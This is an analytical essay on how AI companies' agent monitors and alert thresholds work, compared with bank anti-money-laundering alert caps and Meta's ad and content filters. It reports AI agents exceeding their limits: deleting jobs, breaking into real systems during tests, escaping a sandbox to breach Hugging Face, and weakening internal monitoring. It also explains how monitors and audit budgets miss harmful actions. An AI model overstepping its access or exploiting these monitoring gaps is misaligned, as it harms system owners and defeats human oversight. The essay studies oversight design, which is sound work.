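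The researcher who read about 20 transcripts a week was reading 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 flags, assuming that each flag came from a different session. The sample wasn't random, because flags that the automatic filter discarded had no chance of a full reading, and those that looked alarming in the machine-written summaries may have been almost certain to get one. The 0.2% figure therefore can't be used as the audit share in the catch formula, or to estimate the total number of harmful actions. One harmful action among 20 randomly chosen flags would suggest roughly 500 among the 10,000, but if the pipeline had selected those 20, it might be the only one.

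Anthropic tested the first stage in what it calls an early pilot evaluation. The monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). It also flagged all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute and 98% of another 46. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had generated the 37 attacks, so the perfect score on them is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a newer model's attacks. It caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include an attack, but a sample that small is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on all four tests, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for any of them.

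The next filter had no test results. Suppose it kept 80% of the correct flags, and the researcher opened 70% of those after seeing the summaries. The researcher would then read 0.91 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 51%, of the attacks that the monitor had scored. If the filter kept only 40% and the researcher opened 30% of those, the researcher would read 11%. Both results are compatible with the published 91%. The researcher might also misjudge some of the transcripts they read, since people are bad at spotting rare cases.

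Anthropic also reported that neither its monitor nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring, but if there had been exactly one such action, the first of these imaginary pipelines would have failed to show it to the researcher 49% of the time and the second 89% of the time, even if the monitor had scored it.

### What changed by August

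Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covers events up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* both describe the company's monitoring figures in detail.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model used as first-stage monitor | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
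| Sampling of agents' work | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | From 100% down to 0.02%, depending on the traffic |
| Test of the second stage | None | Yes, with large losses in some cases |
| Transcripts people read each week | About 20 | About 50 |

By August, Anthropic had measured the second stage. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct flags.

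Reviewers can still see more of the correct flags when a filter loses this many. In the earlier worked example, with ten harmful actions among 100,000 a week and a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and just under four correct flags. Reviewers who read 50 of these at random would see 5% of the correct ones. A filter that removed false alarms at Anthropic's rate and also lost half of the correct flags would leave about seven flags, roughly two of them correct. Reviewers could read all seven and see 50% of the correct flags the monitor originally raised.

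That calculation assumes the lost flags are a random half. thezvi considers random losses tolerable because the remaining flags are enough to expose a recurring problem. But the filter might always discard the same kind of harmful action, and that problem could then go unseen however often it happened. thezvi would also give every output a small random chance of being monitored, however harmless it looks, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random.

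The audit budget grew from 20 to 50 transcripts a week, but the published accounts don't give the number of flags in August, so it's unclear whether the audit share also rose. The pipeline sends reviewers the actions it scores as most concerning, so in effect the budget sets the threshold, and if the budget stays fixed, the threshold rises whenever agents do more work. In the worked example, people who read the 50 highest-scoring of 100,000 actions would catch 10% of harmful ones. If the agents took 200,000 actions and people still read 50, they would catch 7%.

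Anthropic omitted descriptions of specific weaknesses in the monitoring from the public version to keep them out of search engines and future training data. That is a sensible reason, and ai.rud.is accepts it but still counts the omission as a loss of transparency. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the pipeline found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None were as severe as those the company already knew about.

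Some AI use at Anthropic was not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started others that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out when they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

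### Eleven months without biological filters

A much larger gap in coverage occurred on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where a single setting disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and the recording of their flags. Between May 2025 and April 2026, contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models there, and most contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers.

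With recording off, the log would have been empty even if the contractors had made dangerous requests every day. According to The Next Web, finding a flagged conversation afterwards meant going back to the raw transcripts. A weekly test on every platform, using a harmless request written to trigger a flag, would probably have exposed the fault within days.

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful answers. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. It also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained interaction over weeks, which a review of so many transcripts would have a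 fair chance of detecting. However, the review relied on a different model to judge what the original classifiers might have caught, up to a year after the messages were sent.

The gap also undermined a published safety estimate. In February, with the filters still off, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from those classifiers. But some 50,000 contractors were exempt in practice, and only the firms that supplied them had vetted them. Anthropic later conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those firms. In August it changed the February rating to "low".

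### A search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic used an agent because it wanted to publish quickly and there were too many transcripts for people to read.

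The first search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. US congressman Greg Casar had already pressed the company on how complete the first search was. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents.

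Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training, many other kinds of tests, and agents that work under other agents. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

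People could not have reviewed this many transcripts. At one minute each, the 9.2 million alone would have taken about 85 years of full-time work, and at 20 minutes each, over 1,700 years. Without machine review, people could realistically have read only a small sample, which would almost certainly have missed the four incidents among 481 million transcripts.

The result is more reassuring if the search rarely misses incidents, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include a miss rate. Finding the four incidents again is a weak test, because the people who designed the search knew about them. Even if they hadn't known, finding all four would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 40%. The first stage also looked only for internet access, so the search provides little evidence about harm that stayed inside Anthropic's own systems.

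AI monitors can miss the same problems as the agents they review. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the most serious of the incidents because they accepted the agent's reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

Human judgement of the incidents also needed correction. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers had to rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examine the models' internal activity to reach this conclusion. Each run had involved 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. An auditor with 20 minutes might well recognise that such a run was harmful, but could hardly establish why it happened.

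Until that summer, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, using automated tools after the tests had finished. At the end of August, it announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

### OpenAI's alert times

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers of machine review before a person responds. OpenAI published it on 29 October, nine days after disclosing that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

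NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's layers of monitoring. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. Another automated investigation follows, and people are the final layer.

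OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. This resembles below-threshold testing, except that the sample is drawn from everything below the threshold and an AI does the checking. The sample can be used to estimate how many harmful cases the probes miss. If the reviewer found ten in the 5% sample, the probes would have missed about 200 in total, plus any that the reviewer failed to recognise.

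The estimate doesn't cover the internal coding agents or the largest training runs. Their activity is sent directly to the AI reviewer without passing through the probes. The reviewer checks it at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space, so the relevant miss rate for these agents is the reviewer's. OpenAI says its evaluations of the system include tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

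OpenAI had earlier reported a less useful figure, that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged. GovAI pointed out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, because a monitor could catch everything they catch and still miss everything subtle.

OpenAI has also published how quickly the new system responds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged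 it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had expanded the system after the Hugging Face incident and knew what it had to catch. An alert within 15 minutes, while training was still under way, is also a clear improvement on finding an incident seven months later. But only incidents that the system caught have alert times, so the average could be short even if the system missed many incidents.

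Three minutes is also too short to be typical of a busy review team. With a single reviewer and 20-minute audits, the queueing formula used earlier gives an average wait of three minutes only if the reviewer is busy about 13% of the time. OpenAI may keep people on call for urgent alerts or review those alerts first. Either would be a good use of staff, but less urgent flags could then wait much longer, and a cut in the audit budget would affect those flags first.

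### METR's review of the August report

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low, as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi also describes the review as affirming Anthropic's rating but questioning its methodology.

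Agreement on those grounds is almost no evidence that the monitor's settings are adequate. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether people read 50 transcripts a week or none. As models become more capable, the reviewers' main reason will weaken and the settings will matter more.

METR was more critical of the monitoring. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone relying on the public report alone is therefore probably overestimating what the pipeline catches, though nothing published indicates by how much.

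The reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account, which limits what they could have found. If they had reviewed the February report the same way, they would have read that the biological classifiers were working and had no way to discover that the classifiers were off for 50,000 people. METR's separate investigation of the four security-test incidents is more likely to find such errors, because Anthropic has agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees pass on confidential information.

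### Thresholds, change histories and who may edit them

No AI company appears to publish the score at which its monitors flag an agent's action, how that score has changed, or which roles may change it. Anthropic's February report includes none of these. The published accounts of its August report and of OpenAI's October system describe sampling rates, layers and response times, but no alert threshold.

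A company may not always have a numerical alert threshold to publish. If it asks a language model whether a transcript looks dangerous, the wording of the question is part of the threshold. Changing "dangerous" to "clearly dangerous" could remove many flags without changing any numerical setting. An outside inspector would need the monitor's instructions as well as its configuration file, and would have to run both versions of the instructions on the same transcripts to measure the effect of the change.

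Two Anthropic risk reports, six months apart, show that the company replaced its monitoring model and had people read more transcripts, but not who approved the changes or what they were meant to achieve. If someone had raised an alert threshold in March and restored it in June, neither report would show it. Companies do sometimes announce changes. Anthropic said in August that it was tightening the criteria for dismissing flags on its training environments, after its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some. Companies have much more reason to announce that they are tightening oversight than that they are loosening it.

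Anthropic has been more open about who can reach its models' weights. It says a second employee must approve any request for access to them or to "other sensitive resources", but it doesn't say whether those include a monitor's settings. In February it also reported that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, which would cover a threshold stored there. By August, thezvi had inferred from the newer report that people no longer did most internal code reviews, so an AI model may now be the main check on changes to the system that monitors AI models.

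Companies can defend keeping the alert threshold secret, because an agent that knew the number could try to stay below it. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the date of the last change or the job title of the person who approved it.

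## Bank alert systems set to fit the size of the staff

AI companies have not published their reasons for choosing their alert thresholds. Some banks' reasons are public because US authorities investigated the banks' anti-money-laundering controls and released what employees had written in memos, emails and minutes.

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to watch for customers who use them to launder money. At a large bank, software checks transactions against a set of rules and raises an alert when, for example, an account receives more than a certain sum within five days. Investigators review the alerts, and if they find no reasonable explanation for the activity, the bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The limits in the rules are alert thresholds, and the number of investigators largely determines the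 audit budget. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also part of the Treasury, examines national banks' monitoring and reporting.

### 500 alerts a month

U.S. Bank, the country's fifth largest, began using a monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts, rather than choosing a score and investigating everything above it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, that number fell from a high of 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew.

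The bank had respectable reasons for this at first. The software's vendor had recommended a fixed number, and in its memos the bank usually justified the cuts by saying it wanted to concentrate on the other part of the system, a set of 22 queries that were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concludes that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. The bank had about 30 investigators as late as 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In June 2013, over 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, triggered alerts for wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited review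 of three queries found that this rule alone had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

The bank knew what it was missing because it had done below-threshold testing since at least 2007. Staff took a sample of cases just outside the limits, had investigators review them like ordinary alerts, and counted how many led to a report. If many do, the bank should lower the threshold and test the next band down, repeating this until a band yields too few reports to justify the investigators' time.

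By October 2009 staff had tested 47 such cases, and 17 had led to a report. That is 36%, though the bank's anti-money-laundering officer gave it as 26% in a memo to the chief compliance officer. If the 47 were a fair sample, the true rate was probably between 24% and 50%. The officer warned in the memo that a regulator could easily argue for investigating more alerts, and that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". In November 2011 staff concluded that, over the past year, an average of half the sampled transactions had led to a report. The rates for the four queries they tested ranged from 30% to 80%.

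In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing. The employee who wrote the minutes justified this by writing that most of the customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway. This was a pretext, based on a small sample in which fewer than half had done so. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the staff to investigate, and the employee deliberately left this out.

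A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived that July and ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. The settings now looked like ordinary thresholds, with no sign that staff size had determined them. The caps on the queries stayed until 2014.

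### How the caps stayed hidden

The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that included monthly alert targets and results of below-threshold tests. But even when examiners asked how it managed its alerts, the bank didn't disclose that staffing determined the caps, a fact that would have shown them what was wrong with the numbers.

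People inside the bank were misled too. The chief compliance officer discouraged the new officers who arrived in 2012 from removing or disclosing the caps, and told them the OCC already knew about the bank's practices. In 2013 the new officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as manipulation of the system's output, but the chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added favourable information about the programme.

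An independent validation of the software might have exposed the problem. The OCC asked for one in 2008, and in 2010 it found that the person who had done it was mainly responsible for running the system. After that, the system's manager kept writing the validations and had a colleague read and sign them. The manager told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and added, "Until we are forced to go there . . . you are sufficient."

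In February 2014, a new OCC examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting its alerts. Bank staff avoided the examiner's questions for several months. Eventually the new anti-money-laundering officer told the bank's chief risk officer that the OCC had never known about the practice, and the bank hired outside lawyers to investigate.

U.S. Bank's parent company accepted criminal charges that prosecutors agreed to defer for two years. The penalties totaled $613 million. The agreement, announced by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, accounted for $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN received another $70 million and the Federal Reserve $15 million. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000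 for failing to prevent the violations. It said subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps on alerts.

### Counting what the bank had missed

U.S. Bank carried out a look-back review as part of its settlement with the OCC. In a look-back, a bank runs old transactions through corrected rules, investigates the new alerts, and files the reports it should have filed at the time. The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million.

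The alert caps and related restrictions accounted for 1,528 of those reports but only about $318 million of the value. Most of the remaining money involved high-risk customers whom the bank had failed to monitor properly. The $719 million therefore overstates what the caps concealed in the periods reviewed. But each part of the review covered only six months, and the caps had lasted at least five years, so the total over the whole period was probably much higher.

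The look-back produced one report for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every two cases in the below-threshold tests. These results are compatible because the tests sampled cases just under the limits of a few queries, while the look-back included cases further below the limits and other kinds of transaction, and one report can cover several alerts. If the bank had assumed that half of the 24,179 alerts would lead to a report, it would have expected over 12,000 reports, nearly six times as many as it filed. Below-threshold testing helps a bank decide whether to lower a threshold slightly, but it is poor evidence about the full range of cases below the threshold.

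Neither method counts crimes, because a report means that an investigator could not explain the activity, and most reports are never followed up in a way that establishes whether a crime occurred. A bank under investigation may also report doubtful cases it would otherwise have dismissed. But FinCEN found that some of U.S. Bank's late reports described potentially serious crimes.

### TD Bank's flat budget

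TD Bank reduced its workload mainly by leaving transactions out of the monitoring system. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) describe a "flat cost paradigm", under which managers expected every department's budget to stay the same each year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

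Between January 2018 and April 2024, the automated system left 92% of the bank's transactions by number unmonitored, worth $18.3 trillion. These included most checks and all domestic transfers through the main electronic payment network. If suspicious transactions had been spread evenly, the bank could have caught no more than 8% of them, even with perfect rules and unlimited investigators.

Some of the existing monitoring could achieve very little. In 2020 the bank added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two rules designed for wire transfers. The rules raised an alert only when more than $10,000 came into an account, or more than $9,000 went out, within five days. Zelle customers could move at most $10,000 in 30 days, so they would hardly ever trigger either rule. The bank nevertheless told the OCC that it was monitoring Zelle.

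FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) gives further examples, though TD Bank neither admits nor denies the facts in it that go beyond its guilty pleas. Managers reviewing the rules for high-risk countries approved only changes that would reduce false alarms or leave their number the same, so the bank could drop a country that had become safer but couldn't add one that had become more dangerous. By 2018 it had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive expressed concern the next year, the global head of anti-money laundering proposed, among other things, to "scale back review or investigative rigor". That would have cleared the queue faster but would probably have lowered the reviewer hit rate.

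TD Bank's managers knew about the U.S. Bank case, but that bank's $613 million penalty was not enough to deter them. After the 2018 settlement, one of them assured an oversight committee that TD Bank did a lot of testing below each of its thresholds. In fact the bank had effectively stopped, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules.

Three money-laundering networks moved over $670 million through TD Bank. Da Ying Sze, who led one of them, tried numerous financial institutions and said that TD Bank's policies were by far the most permissive, so most of the money went there. This supports the game theorists' assumption that offenders respond to the level of scrutiny, although Sze may have meant how the branches handled cash rather than the alert settings. The alert settings did help his network, because the bank had switched off several rules for large business cash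 deposits in 2011, intending to adjust and restore them, and left them off until late 2022.

### Block's backlog

Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and over 169,000 by 2020, according to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), the company's $40 million settlement with New York's financial regulator. Cash App was gaining customers quickly, and new monitoring tools were also raising more alerts than the staff could handle. From early 2021 to September 2022, reports came an average of 129 days after the alert, and some took over a year, during which suspicious activity could continue.

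An examiner could count the 169,000 alerts in Block's backlog, but U.S. Bank had set its software not to raise some alerts, so those never appeared in a queue. Inspectors who look only for backlogs may therefore be harder on a company that leaves its threshold alone than on one that raises it until the queue disappears.

Block also had thresholds that the regulator considered too high. It used data from two vendors to check whether Bitcoin was going to digital wallets with links to terrorism. For one vendor's data, the system raised an alert only when a wallet's exposure to such links exceeded 1%, and blocked a payment automatically only when it exceeded 10%. Sending any amount to a terrorism-connected wallet is illegal. The regulator objected that Block had set its alert threshold above zero without a risk analysis to support it.

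### The argument for fewer alerts

Most bank alerts are false alarms, and they take attention away from real problems. Even in U.S. Bank's look-back, which concentrated on known gaps, only one alert in eleven led to a report. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings at TD Bank produced so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers and transactions. Raising the alert thresholds might have helped investigators catch more real problems.

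U.S. Bank's cap on alerts may have been a reasonable way to use the staff it had. If investigators can review only 500 cases, they should normally review the 500 with the highest scores, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies. The bank's mistake was keeping the cap at 500 after its own tests showed that many of the next-highest-scoring cases were also worth reporting. The cap would have been easy to defend if only one in 1,000 of those cases had led to a report.

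US law requires monitoring to reflect the risk, which allows a bank to raise a threshold if it can show that alerts just below it would yield little of value. These cases don't establish how low that yield must be. A yield of 50% clearly justifies more investigators and a yield of 0.1% probably doesn't, but a bank and its regulator could reasonably disagree about 5%.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the US federal banking regulators tried to reduce some of the work. They issued guidance that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report. Banks also do not have to conduct a separate review after filing one to see whether the activity has continued. The guidance did not change any bank's alert thresholds. It could free investigators to review more alerts, but a bank that keeps no record of why it dismissed an alert will find it harder to check later whether its investigators were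 right.

### What enforcement cases can show

The bank cases provide evidence of motive, which the field experiments and AI companies' reports lack. U.S. Bank's employees wrote that staffing determined the number of alerts, and they had no reason to invent something so damaging. The documents also show that the tests revealed a problem, the bank declined to pay for more staff, and then it stopped the tests.

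However, the authorities were making a case against the banks, and they chose which documents to quote. A bank may also agree to an unfavourable account to end an investigation. The look-back figures are less open to selective quotation, though they still depend on the investigators' judgement.

These cases don't show how common such caps are. FinCEN had penalised other banks for the same practice before it fined LaFontaine, so U.S. Bank was not unique. But the records omit banks that hid their caps successfully, which makes the practice look rarer than it is, and banks whose caps did no harm, which makes it look more harmful than it is. For the same reason, the cases don't show how well penalties deter the practice. U.S. Bank's penalty did not deter TD Bank, but it may have led other banks to quietly remove their caps.

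### Banks and AI companies compared

| | US banks | AI companies monitoring their own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the monitor scores | Mostly customers' | The company's own AI model's |
| Duty to report what reviewers find | Banks must report suspicious transactions | No general duty to report individual flagged actions |
| Outside inspection | Government examiners can request minutes and test results | Evaluators get access on the company's terms |
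| Yield just below the threshold | Half the cases in one year of U.S. Bank's tests | Unpublished, and probably far lower |
| Checking old records | Look-back reviews, sometimes under a regulator's order | Voluntary searches of stored transcripts |

In Anthropic's August 2026 arrangement, as at U.S. Bank, review capacity in effect set the threshold, since people could read about 50 transcripts a week. Unlike the bank, Anthropic disclosed the number. Nothing public suggests that it hid evidence of what the remaining transcripts contained, but outsiders can't tell whether 50 is enough because Anthropic hasn't published the results of any below-threshold tests.

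Such tests would be harder for an AI company. U.S. Bank needed only 47 cases to see that it had a problem. In the worked example, about one in 440 actions just below the threshold was harmful, so a sample of 47 would have only a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the company would need to audit about 1,300 actions, which would take more than a year at 20 a week. A stronger AI model could speed this up by checking the sample first, as OpenAI does with activity that its probes have cleared, but the test could then miss any harmful actions that the model missed.

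AI companies have an advantage over banks in look-backs, because a transcript can contain everything an agent read, wrote and did, while a bank's records show where money went but often not why. A company that keeps its transcripts can run a better monitor over them years later, as Anthropic did for its contractor platforms. It could also rerun the old monitor at a lower threshold to find out what was missed because of a past change to the settings. For that, the company must also have recorded its earlier settings and had the monitor running at the time.

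An AI company probably has a stronger incentive than a bank to limit what its reviewers find. A bank that finds a launderer may lose a profitable customer, but an AI company that finds a harmful action by its own model may have to delay or withdraw its main product. Banks also face examiners with legal powers, who still took years to uncover U.S. Bank's caps. If an AI company capped its flags at the number its reviewers could read and recorded a false reason in the minutes, no outside examiner would routinely have the power to ask for those minutes.

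## Thresholds set by those they constrain, in advertising, content moderation and policing

U.S. Bank set its alert thresholds to suit the size of its staff. Other organisations have set thresholds to protect their revenue or to keep their work moving. Meta chose the confidence score its software must reach before banning an advertiser or removing a post. British police chiefs chose how closely two faces must match before facial recognition software suggests a suspect.

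### Scam advertising at Meta

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on leaked documents from several Meta departments, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win ad auctions, a surcharge Meta calls a penalty bid.

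Any such threshold implies a judgement about the relative costs of wrongful bans and missed fraudsters. If an advertiser is fraudulent with probability p, a ban is worthwhile when p times the cost of missing a fraudster exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of banning an honest business. A 95% threshold therefore implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. That ratio is defensible, since a ban could ruin a small shop that depends on its Facebook ads. But suppose a missed fraudster costs the company 1 unit and the victims 18. The total is then 19, the same as for a wrongful ban, and the best threshold for everyone together is 50%.

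According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit counted revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

The team may ban only advertisers who score above the threshold, and only until the lost revenue reaches the ceiling. Suppose 100 advertisers score above 95%, another 100 score between 90% and 95%, and each brings in $1 million in six months. At the 95% threshold, the team bans 100 advertisers and the company loses $100 million. Lowering the threshold to 90% makes 200 advertisers eligible, but the team reaches the ceiling after banning 135. A more accurate detector wouldn't let the team ban more than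 135 either, because banning a fraudster loses as much revenue as banning an honest advertiser of the same size.

A ceiling on lost revenue also protects the biggest spenders, because banning one of them loses as much revenue as banning many small advertisers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

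Meta was earning about $7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion every six months, from ads with clear signs of fraud. If the team had spent its whole $135 million allowance on removing those ads, it could have removed about 4% of them by value. The real share could be higher, because another advertiser usually takes the empty slot and replaces some of the lost revenue. Stone's claim that the limit was soft also has some support. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had together brought in $67 million a month, enough to use up the allowance in two months if no other ads had replaced them.

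The documents also show that in the second half of 2024, a Meta review team working on Chinese advertisers reduced the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. On 2024 Chinese revenue of $18.4 billion, the seven-point rise is worth about $1.3 billion a year. Disbanding the team wasn't the only cause, since Meta also readmitted smaller Chinese ad agencies, 4,000 of them according to Fortune (2025), and shelved other measures. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

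Many ads from Meta's main Chinese partners also stayed up after the software flagged them, until a person could review them. If the staff were busy, the review could take days or never happen. For these ads, a shortage of reviewers had the same effect as a higher threshold.

Penalties changed Meta's behaviour only when they were large enough. The company expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the ads that carried the most legal risk. In Taiwan, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so the company verified its advertisers there.

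Meta says the leaked documents give a selective view. Their best-known figure is that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods. Meta disputes this, saying it was a rough estimate that included many legitimate ads. It also points to a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams or that users had stopped bothering to report them. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

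The leak led to lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America cited both the 95% threshold and the 0.15% limit in a complaint (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). Rhode Island sued in October 2026, and Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew*. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025 and wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026. It has asked a court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it doesn't promise in its terms of service to shield users from all misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*).

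The documents are good evidence of what Meta's staff believed, because staff wrote them for colleagues and had little reason to make the company look bad. They are weaker evidence of how typical those beliefs were, since whoever leaked the documents may have chosen the most damaging ones. The lawsuits may help if courts order Meta to produce the rest.

### An announced change to Meta's content filters

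Meta announced another change openly on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before they removed any post, and that Meta would act on less serious violations only after a user complained. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes him calling this a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts.

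Meta later published figures on both kinds of error. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, according to a statement quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy site that favours looser moderation. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50%, while the amount of rule-breaking content stayed about the same in most categories.

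Halving the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily make the filters more accurate. Suppose Meta removes ten million items, 15% of them wrongly. If removals and mistakes both halve, it removes five million, and 15% are still wrong. Meta makes 750,000 fewer mistakes but leaves up 4.25 million more rule-breaking items. The actual result was probably better than this, because 50% was the largest fall in removals, not the average. By the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that over 90% of removals on Facebook were correct, according to The Post Millennial, which suggests that accuracy improved.

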